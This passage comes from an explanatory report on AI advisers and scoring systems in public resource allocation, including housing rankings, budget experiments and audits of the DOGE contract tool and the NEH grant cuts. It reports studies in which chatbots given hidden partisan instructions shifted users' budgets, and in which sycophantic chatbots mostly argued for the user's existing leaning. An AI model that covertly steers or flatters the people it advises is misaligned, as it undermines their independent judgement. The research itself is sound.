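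Finally, Pokharel and colleagues compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions by calculating how often a household that received intensive housing help ranked above one that did not, where 50% is no better than chance. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the official score, about 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek, though the margins of error for the score and Llama overlap. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores reached 58%. Because the official scores matched the caseworkers' decisions so poorly for these groups, a model could hardly have matched both.

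These figures are low partly because help depends on which flat is empty that week, not necessarily because caseworkers choose at random. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied an earlier period in St. Louis, from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no formula to follow. They trained a program on 34 facts about each household, and on the same kind of measure it scored 95% for predicting who got emergency shelter and 94% for longer-term transitional housing. These scores are not directly comparable with the language models' 62% or 52%, because only the program had learned from caseworkers' own decisions.

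In about a quarter of the cases, the caseworkers departed from simple rules that explained most of their decisions. The households they moved up from emergency shelter to transitional housing were expected to benefit more than randomly chosen households. This is good evidence of skill, although the expected benefits came from a statistical model. The simple rules also tended to favour men for transitional housing, possibly because of differences in health or addiction. A language model that imitated the caseworkers would learn both the skill and that tendency, and a high score for imitation would not distinguish the two.

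### Two kinds of inconsistency

A model can also contradict itself within a single run, when its choices among three households form a cycle, as majority votes sometimes do. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted such cycles in the St. Louis data and in records of emergency-department patients. Their measure compares the number of cycles, T, with the largest number possible:

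ζ = 1 − T/T_max

A model that never contradicts itself has a ζ of 1. With many households, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of trios that form a cycle. If 10% of trios form a cycle, ζ is about 0.6. If the model answers at random, about a quarter of trios form a cycle and ζ is about 0.

Fewer contradictions did not always mean a more stable ranking. Of three small models, Llama had the fewest cycles in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run, even though it had the most cycles in three of the four. The researchers suggest comparing every pair in a sample of 30 households, which takes 435 questions, before ranking everyone. If cycles are common, asking more questions will not make the model's judgements consistent. If cycles are rare but the rankings still change, the city probably needs to ask about more pairs.

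These checks take little effort and need no outside standard for comparison, so a city should run them first. They cannot establish that a ranking is fair, because a program that always sorted households alphabetically would pass both.

### Lead tests, bus fares and reasons for laws

Distributing lead-testing kits has a clearer aim than managing a waiting list for housing. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked models to distribute 1,000 kits for testing children's blood for lead among Chicago's neighbourhoods, and did the same for New York and Washington, D.C. Average accuracy was 0.46, and the best model, ChatGPT 5 with its Deep Research feature, reached 0.66. The researchers scored the models against their own standard, which combined how many tested children had high lead levels, how many children were untested, and how many residents relied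 on public health insurance. A model could lose marks for leaving out insurance, which is only an indirect sign of risk. But models also made mistakes by almost any standard. They often overlooked West Englewood, one of the two Chicago neighbourhoods with the highest lead levels, and sometimes relied on old data or on a neighbourhood's reputation.

Bus fares are harder because residents want different things. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had language models vote on 27 combinations of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee on behalf of 77 communities in Chicago and 88 in Houston. Under a conventional transport model, which estimates journeys and costs, the best options for Chicago both had a fare of $0.75 and a sales tax of 1.5%. The driver fee was 50 cents if the goal was to maximise total benefit, or $1 if it was to make the worst-off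 traveller as well off as possible.

GPT-4o's voters also wanted the low fare, but chose a 1% tax in all ten rounds. Claude 3.5's voters chose 0.5% in six rounds and 1% in four. In Houston, GPT-4o's voters chose 0.5%, although 1.5% again came out best in the transport model. Real residents may dislike the tax just as much, or the models may have repeated a stereotype about voters, but nobody held a real vote to check. When the researchers replaced Chicago's 77 communities with one average resident, the same policy still won eight of ten rounds, so giving each community its own voter had little effect on the result.

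Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely justification of each. Another language model scored each answer out of 5 for how closely it matched the official reasons in the proposal's memorandum. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.7 and 4.0. No answer scored below 3. Longer answers tended to score higher, so the gap between the models may partly reflect length.

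The models did best on laws that implemented EU directives and worst on proposals with particular local motives, such as one that reserved money for a religious institution. Their answers to the harder cases were plausible but unfounded. The test is also limited because a memorandum contains the reasons that a bill's sponsors are willing to publish. A model that predicts those reasons well can write a convincing case for a bill, including one that excludes people, but may be unable to judge whether the bill deserves to pass.

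### Choosing a yardstick

Each yardstick answers a different question, and a sensible adviser could depart from any of them.

| Yardstick | What a close match would suggest | Why a good adviser might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Current budgets | The plan is close to what the government already does | The government may already be neglecting someone |
| Experts | At least one informed person would choose the same policy | Other experts, or the people affected, may disagree |
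| Official scores | The model can apply the adopted rule | The rule may measure need badly |
| Caseworkers' decisions | The model can reproduce local practice | Practice may depend on vacancies or prejudice |
| Simulated voters | The policy fits a model's picture of residents | Real residents may vote differently |

A city could test an AI adviser without first choosing a yardstick, by starting with cases on which every reasonable yardstick agrees. Staff could take old housing applications, remove the names, and make 50 pairs in which one household is worse off in every relevant way and would gain at least as much from a flat. An adviser that picks the better-off household in ten of the pairs is unfit for the job, whichever theory of justice the council prefers.

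The council could then add 50 pairs in which the household in greater need would gain less. Before anyone sees the model's answers, the council has to decide in writing whether need or gain should prevail, and by how much. The answers should be judged against that decision. If the model follows it in 48 cases, the council knows that the model can carry out its policy, and residents who dislike the result know that the council is responsible. Comparing the model with caseworkers is still worthwhile, because a disagreement may reveal something that the council forgot to write down.

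Past applications leave out anyone who never applied, so the test needs other cases too. Shelter staff could describe people they know who are not on the register, and disabled residents could propose help that is not on the list. If the adviser's recommendation would leave these people with nothing, a high score on any measure in the table is no reason to accept it.

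## Experiments on people who take a model's advice

In several experiments, a model's advice changed people's priorities. Governments count on officials being able to reject an AI adviser's recommendations. The EU's AI Act, for example, relies on human oversight to limit the risks AI systems pose to fundamental rights. But oversight protects people from an adviser's bad priorities only if the official notices them and keeps to better ones.

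### A mayor's budget before and after a chat

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each person sent a proposed budget to a chatbot for feedback, then exchanged at least three messages with it before submitting a final budget. All the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made some argue as liberals and others as conservatives, while a third version stayed neutral. Nobody told the participants that a chatbot might be partisan.

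People shifted towards the chatbot's political leaning even when that leaning was opposed to their own. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans' services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

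The Democrats' average change would cut $570,000 from education in a $10 million budget. The four largest changes in the table differed clearly from those of people in the same party who used the neutral chatbot, but the four smaller ones might be due to chance.

The partisan chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but focused on different topics. The conservative chatbot stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equality and the needs of vulnerable residents. An official who checked such advice for false statements might find none.

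Noticing the bias did not seem to reduce its influence. About 54% of the people who used a partisan chatbot recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their budgets and those of people who hadn't noticed, though the study may have been too small to detect one. People who said they knew more than average about AI were swayed somewhat less in a few comparisons, which is weak evidence that training would help.

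In a second task, people discussed policies they knew little about, such as multifamily housing. Only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with 48% in the budget task. Even the neutral chatbot made people in both parties more favourable towards policies that liberals usually support. An adviser can therefore influence people even when nobody has told it to take a side.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and an ordinary product would not have instructions to be this partisan. The participants also knew nothing about the city and did not answer to voters, so they had less reason to resist than a real mayor would. But later work suggests that newer models can also influence people and that open partisanship is not necessary. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points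 towards her on a 100-point scale. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave chatbots that seemed neutral a particular value, such as fiscal conservatism, then measured people's preferences for the US budget. It concludes that subtle framing can shape such judgements without misinformation.

### How a prediction can change the goal

A risk score can change what people try to achieve, even though it makes no political argument. Kube and colleagues (2022) showed this with the ten pairs of St. Louis households that Pokharel and colleagues later gave to language models. They recruited 458 people online to decide which household in each pair should get scarce transitional housing and which should go to an emergency shelter. Everyone saw facts such as income and disability. Some also saw whether each household's predicted chance of needing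 homeless services again within two years was low, medium or high under each kind of help.

Suppose family A's risk would be high after a shelter and medium after transitional housing, while family B's would be medium after a shelter and low after transitional housing. Someone deciding which family gets transitional housing will choose A if they want to help the most vulnerable, or B if they want the best final outcome. Comparing how much each family would gain does not settle the choice, because transitional housing lowers both families' risk by one level.

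In a final task, participants saw only the predictions. The researchers gave 179 of them no goal, and 161 of these followed one of the two principles consistently. Of the 126 who had seen predictions in earlier tasks, 82 (65%) favoured the best outcomes, compared with 12 of the 35 (34%) who had not. Since the researchers had decided at random who saw predictions earlier, exposure probably explains most of the difference. The results suggest that about a third of people favour the most vulnerable whether or not they have seen predictions before, a third favour the best outcomes either way, and a third switch to outcomes after seeing predictions. Nobody had told these participants that the aim was to prevent returns to homelessness, but seeing such returns predicted in every case could easily give that impression.

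Predictions also made people apply their own principle more strictly. Without predictions, participants who favoured the vulnerable and those who favoured outcomes both chose the household with the better prospects in a little over four of the ten pairs. When predictions were shown, the first group chose that household in 2.7 pairs on average and the second group in 6.8. Giving such predictions to caseworkers in a housing office could therefore make a family's chances depend more on which caseworker handles their case.

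A shift in priorities would have far more influence over who gets housed if the office displayed risk more precisely. Using real records, Kube and colleagues calculated how often the two principles would select different households. With two households and three risk levels, the selections differed only 1.5% of the time. With five households competing for one place and risk shown as exact percentages, they differed 63% of the time.

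The participants were mostly white men without experience of the work, so caseworkers might hold to their principles better. But caseworkers also face pressure that the participants did not, because under US policy they are supposed to put the households at greatest risk first, while evaluations of their services often count how many households return. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise the same concern about decisions to release defendants before trial. More accurate predictions may not improve such decisions if they lead people to care more about reducing risk and less about everything else.

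### Professionals, caseworkers and newer models

Online volunteers have little reason to check advice, so experiments on them may exaggerate how readily people follow it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found strong over-reliance mainly in studies where participants had no stake in the task or no relevant expertise. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, over-reliance was much weaker or absent.

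Experience does not fully protect people from following bad advice, though. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had help from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others had help from one that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The second group followed its system's advice as much as the first group did.

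Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair system did not show this tendency, and those advised by the discriminatory system were biased against women. The professionals did not follow the advice closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Advice that people often reject can still reverse the direction of discrimination if it is biased in the same direction in every case.

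The fair system did not remove nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. In interviews, 13 of them said their role was to represent their employer and that they would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. For much the same reason, a housing officer whose department wants a low cost per case might approve a plan that excludes people.

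Other officials pay little attention to the advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but noticed extreme ones. Such inattention limits both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from good ones.

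People can follow a model's wrong advice and fail to follow its right advice within the same hour. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 hard questions about food benefits. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right, and those whose chatbot was nearly always right got 76%. On questions that most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

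Those questions had correct answers that the caseworkers could, in principle, have known, whereas no manual specifies how much weight to give need. People may hold to their values more firmly than to their knowledge of benefit rules, but the budget experiment gives little reason to rely on this.

The best evidence on newer models is more encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on about 1,500 Americans. Each participant faced ten of 30 tasks, which included sharing money with a stranger and judging a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. In each task, participants said which way they were leaning, sometimes talked to a chatbot, and then decided. About 62% of the considerations the chatbots raised supported the user's leaning.

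Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected this to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, the gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Participants also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, the gap shrank less.

This effect has benefits and drawbacks for a council. It was about as large on moral tasks as on others, and people who agree more about a moral question are not necessarily closer to the right answer. If five councillors who disagree about rent help and supported flats each consult the same model, they may disagree less by the time they meet, and residents may never hear the case for the flats.

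Officials may also affect the advice by how they ask for it. AlgorithmWatch reports that officials are sometimes advised to tell a chatbot which minister they are briefing. Since the chatbots in the experiment raised more points in favour of the view the user leaned towards, an official should probably ask for the arguments on each side before mentioning what anyone wants.

### What might help

Warning people about bias has had mixed results. It made no difference to the professionals in Italy and Germany. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans and GPT-4.1, found that people were harder to persuade if they thought the model was politically biased. Some had seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the party they opposed. The conversations were about economic questions on which the participants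 disagreed with most economists, so the warnings may have protected mistaken beliefs by making people trust the model less without helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

Explanations are also of little use to people who haven't been told what to do with them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in mock parole decisions. But the discriminatory system in Gaudeul and colleagues' study influenced professionals even though they could see on the screen that it gave applicants a higher grade for being male. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

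Stating the objective is a promising form of guidance. In Kube and colleagues' final task, one additional group was told to favour the most vulnerable households and another to favour the best outcomes, and their choices reflected these instructions. This is modest evidence, because the researchers included these groups only to check that the task worked. Still, the people who switched principles after seeing predictions had no stated goal, and a council can supply one at almost no cost.

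The popular suggestion that officials decide before they see a model's advice is not enough by itself. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' experiment all submitted a budget before they saw any advice, and they still changed it afterwards. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have reduced the advice's effect. Having a first budget from each mayor did let the researchers see the effect by comparing it with the second.

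None of these experiments tested whether people choose better when an adviser shows them several plans based on different values. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, which hints that showing several plans might matter. An official who saw the best case for supported flats beside the best case for rent help would at least know there was a choice.

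Making it easy to disagree with a model should help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If a housing officer can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it, the department should expect few rejections. The same applies to officials who review contracts and grants that an AI system has flagged.

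Training may improve judgement as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to over-rely on an algorithm. But they differ from the public in more than their training, and identifying a target is a question of fact.

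### What to ask of a reviewer

Human review is most dependable when the reviewer has something definite to check the advice against. A housing officer can check whether an applicant's income is correct, or whether a ranking follows a written rule that puts applicants' need before how much they would gain. Without such a rule, the officer can judge the ranking only by their own sense of what matters, which the advice may already have changed.

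Reviewing cases one at a time is also a poor way to find a consistent bias. Each manager who picks a slightly better-graded man over a woman can defend that choice, and the pattern appears only when many decisions are counted together. This is why Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions regularly.

A city could test whether an AI adviser influences its housing officers by recording each officer's first choice, the adviser's recommendation and the final decision. Suppose officers change their minds in 60 of 500 cases, and 50 of those changes take a flat from a more vulnerable household and give it to one with better prospects. The adviser is then probably changing the city's priorities, even if every officer believes they decided independently. The council can compare the pattern with its written objective and decide whether to withdraw the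 adviser.

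## What audits and case reports show about systems in use

Hospitals and governments have used scoring systems long enough for outsiders to check some of them. An audit compares a system's decisions about everyone it scored with an independent measure of need, so it can count exclusion errors. A case report follows particular people or decisions through interviews, leaked code or court documents. It can show how someone lost help, and sometimes which words in a prompt were responsible, but not how common such losses are.

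### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for one of these programmes, based on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th percentile.

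A health care algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, and it used each patient's predicted cost in the coming year as a proxy for need. Although the algorithm did not use race, Black patients at the automatic cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker on average to get the same score.

The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would have underestimated how ill Black patients were. The reasons for the lower cost may include poverty, poor transport and distrust of doctors.

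The audit's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can fully predict. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. This comparison is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing only what the algorithm predicts.

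Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most chronic illnesses would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The researchers then worked with the developer to fix the algorithm. HealthExec reported that retraining it to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. That figure describes the algorithm's scores, so finding out whether more Black patients got a nurse would take a separate audit of enrolment. According to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, New York State officials asked the seller, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the product did not discriminate.

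Giving such an algorithm more information can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to this case to examine which facts about patients an algorithm should use. Suppose people who live far from a hospital visit it less often but are just as ill. Adding distance would improve predictions of cost but move those patients down the list.

### A five-year limit and a housing questionnaire

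The UK's score for allocating donated livers estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score counts survival over only the next five years, so no patient can get credit for more than five extra years, however young they are. The figures in this example are invented.

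| | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Expected years alive out of the next five, without one | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Benefit counted over five years | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |

The older patient comes first, although the younger one would gain 18 more years over a lifetime. This can happen even if every prediction in the table is correct, because it follows from the choice of horizon. Anyone who can read the formula can find this problem, but learning how often the horizon changes who gets a liver requires patient records.

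A longer horizon would be an obvious fix, but it would require predictions further into the future, which are less reliable, and it would move older patients down the list. Doctors and statisticians can estimate the size of both effects, but whoever is accountable for the transplant service should decide how much an extra year of life at 70 counts relative to one at 40.

Bias is harder to prove in the VI-SPDAT housing questionnaire. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey and colleagues, 2019) found that White clients in several US communities scored higher on average than clients of colour, as they did in Los Angeles. This gap alone doesn't establish bias, since the groups might differ in need. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with diagnoses and blood tests, but the VI-SPDAT relies on what people tell a stranger about drug use, illness and violence. Someone who distrusts the interviewer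 may deny these problems and get a low score.

An auditor could avoid this problem by checking what happened to clients later. If Black clients with a score of 6 are hospitalized or die on the street as often as White clients with a score of 9, the questionnaire is underestimating Black clients' need. OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced in 2020 that it would phase out the questionnaire, and Los Angeles has worked with university researchers on a replacement. A new questionnaire needs the same check, because shorter or politer questions can still miss people who don't trust the person asking.

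### Two ways of finding poor households

Jordan's Takaful programme gave cash to poor families. Its algorithm ranked applicants from least poor to poorest by weighting 57 indicators of their circumstances. In *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch described families who lost out because of how the system used those indicators. For example, owning a car counted against a family, even if the family needed it to fetch water and could not always afford the fuel. High electricity use also made a household look richer, though poor families often have old appliances that waste power.

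These interviews are good evidence that particular indicators can be misleading. They can't show what share of poor Jordanian families the algorithm missed, because people who agree to be interviewed about a refusal are not a random sample of applicants. To estimate that share, auditors would visit a random sample of households, including some that never applied, measure their living conditions, and compare the results with the ranking. The government could also publish the weights, which would let families see why a ten-year-old car mattered so much.

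Togo's Novissi programme sent money to people's phones during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government had no register of who was poor. As Esnaashari and colleagues describe, Aiken and colleagues (2022) used survey data to train an algorithm to recognise patterns of poverty in phone records, and the programme paid the poorest people first. The survey also gave the researchers an independent measure of poverty, so they could audit the programme by calculating how many poor people each targeting method would miss.

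In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken and colleagues report that the phone-based method made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the area-based alternatives the government was considering, but 9% to 35% more than methods that would have required a full register of households. These percentages are relative. If targeting by area missed 500 of every 1,000 poor people, the phone-based method would miss between 395 and 480. If a register-based method missed 400, the phone-based method would miss between 436 and 540.

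The two comparisons inform different decisions. In 2020, Togo needed to distribute money quickly and had no register, so the phone data were probably the best option available. A government planning a permanent programme has time to build a register, and on this evidence it should. Even then, it would have to look for people whom both methods miss, because phone data exclude anyone without a SIM card and a register may omit people with no fixed home.

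The strength of the evidence against each programme depends on who had access to what information. Togo's algorithm has published error rates, some of them unfavourable, because its designers measured them. For Takaful, there are vivid accounts of exclusion but no comparable rates. Nobody has measured both programmes in the same way, so this difference in evidence doesn't show that Takaful excluded a larger share of poor people.

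### Contracts for veterans' care

In February 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, sent Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). On his second day, he finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing contracts. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could apparently do without them.

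ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) reproduces the tool's prompt. A few phrases in it largely defined what the department should value.

| Words in the prompt | What the model had to decide | One result |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple layers removed from veterans care" | How closely a service must be connected to a patient | It flagged internet services for VA offices |
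| "easily be replaced by in-house W2 employees" | Which work salaried staff could take on | It gave this reason for a third of the contracts it flagged, during a hiring freeze |
| "soft services" | Which support work a hospital can do without | It flagged many audit and compliance contracts, although the prompt listed audits as exceptions |

Nearly every justification for flagging a contract included some form of the phrase "direct patient care". A nurse at a bedside provides direct care but depends on equipment, records and an internet connection. The prompt exempted medical equipment and computer systems that directly supported care, but the model had to classify equipment as "critical" or not without any information about how the department's hospitals work.

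The tool also gave the model too little text, only the first 10,000 characters of each contract (roughly 2,500 words). This was partly because Lavingia had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded every basic detail as "not found" and flagged the contract anyway, because nothing in the text it received proved that the service was essential.

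In that case, the tool listed contracts unless their worth was shown, a value judgement that nobody had written down clearly. Lavingia could have told the model to send any contract with missing information to a person. Later corrections pushed the tool further towards flagging contracts. The prompt included clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and ProPublica found that all of them concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. If nobody ever corrects a tool for flagging too much, errors of that kind will tend to accumulate.

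The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia admitted the tool made mistakes but said people reviewed every contract before ending it. The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

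It is hard to tell how many cancellations the tool caused. The Hospitalist's *AVAHO Implores VA Secretary Collins to Use Caution Amid Rapid Changes* reports that the department announced 585 cancellations on March 3, two weeks before Lavingia arrived. Democratic staff on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, and lawmakers complained that the department's lists were incomplete and inaccurate, according to ProPublica. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. A contract on the tool's list may have been cancelled for another reason.

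The published evidence also doesn't give an error rate, because reporters wrote about the most striking mistakes. The department could measure one by drawing 200 flagged and 200 unflagged contracts at random and asking hospital staff, without telling them which were flagged, what would happen to patients if each contract ended. This would show how often the tool flagged essential services and how often it missed wasteful contracts.

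Claims about savings need checking too. Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. The office found that DOGE had claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending a military health computing contract that had not been ended. The claim remained on DOGE's website. The contract had no known connection with the AI tool, but a council weighing lost services against money saved would need accurate figures for both.

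### Grants that relate "at all" to DEI

Grant cuts at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and public history, are better documented because scholars sued. In April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. The judge's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how DOGE chose which grants to end.

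The agency's staff first rated each grant for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", which presidential orders had told agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no experience of grants, then went through grants that staff had rated as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and fit into 120 characters.

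Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" also meant that any connection to DEI was enough. A grant to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses counted as DEI because the texts would provide insight into Jewish thought. So did a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to digitise books with movable flaps. If Fox had asked whether a project's main purpose was to promote a defined list of policies, ChatGPT would probably have answered "No" for many of these projects.

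The question also conflicted with the law that created the agency, in which Congress told it to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including that of minority, rural and tribal communities. Yet Fox had earlier used "tribal" as a search term to find grants to cut, and ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise African-American newspapers because it preserved "underrepresented voices". This fits the definition of an exclusionary policy, since the programme's aims gave no reason to exclude these subjects and some reason to favour them. Because the bias was in the question, a politically neutral model would have been little protection.

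The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT. He noticed that some made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and a colleague rejected his recommendation. Experiments on human oversight mostly test whether reviewers notice bad advice, but in this case the reviewer noticed it and had no power to act on it.

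ChatGPT's answers may have changed fewer outcomes than the examples suggest. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so roughly 97% were cancelled. Some were cancelled without any DEI label, and McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". For many grants, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a decision that DOGE would have made anyway. This still matters, because a spreadsheet full of individual explanations makes it look as if each grant was reviewed individually.

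On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful because they violated the rights to free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The use of AI was not itself a ground for the ruling. The government had argued that a court would need to consider each grant separately to decide whether its DEI label was correct. McMahon replied that the labels' accuracy did not matter, since even an incorrect label was enough to mark a grant for termination.

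The order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and treat them as having no effect. It does not require immediate payment. One writer's grant required her to take a year's leave from her job, and she cannot get that year back even if the legal challenge succeeds completely.

Without the lawsuit, the public might never have seen the prompt. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. Court records have limits as evidence because lawyers collect them to settle a legal dispute. But witnesses testify under oath and both sides can challenge the facts, which makes this account more reliable than most reports about AI in government.

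### One score for every scheme

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh is building a system that could affect far more people than either American case. The Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur has developed a Family Score that uses existing government data to assess how well off each household is. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) reports the institute's finding, announced in September, that its combination of AI models can outperform conventional surveys at little extra cost.

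That is encouraging if it is true, because surveys have problems too. The South First's *AP's Unified Family Survey* describes weak internet connections, locked houses, tired staff and residents who worried about giving the state so much personal information. But a model could estimate most households' circumstances more accurately than a survey and still do worse for families with few official records, such as those of migrant workers. The state should measure how many poor households each method misses, with separate figures for groups likely to be missing from the data.

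The harm from a wrong score depends on how the state uses it. The South First's *Andhra Pradesh to introduce Smart Family Card as single gateway* describes a plan to give 14 million households a card that could become their only route to welfare schemes. If the database wrongly described 2% of these households, the errors would affect 280,000 of them.

A single gateway also concentrates errors on the same people. If five schemes each miss 10% of eligible families and their errors are unrelated, only one eligible family in 100,000 would miss out on all five. If the schemes share one score that misses 10%, one eligible family in ten could miss out on all five. In practice, errors are usually related, since a family without documents will struggle with every scheme, but sharing a score removes whatever protection the differences between schemes provided. The state could keep some of that protection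 by letting people apply to a scheme directly when their score looks wrong.

Definitions can also exclude people. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister has complained that large families split into smaller ones to receive more benefits. IANS's *Andhra Pradesh CM directs officials to encourage joint families in welfare schemes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told officials to finish mapping family units before issuing new pensions. Existing pensioners would keep theirs. If the mapping puts a widow in the same family as the son she lives with, she may appear financially comfortable even if he gives her no money, and improving the AI models would not correct that. Research on Peru's household targeting system, summarised in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, likewise argues that such systems can change how a government defines poverty and who it thinks deserves support.

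### What the law requires

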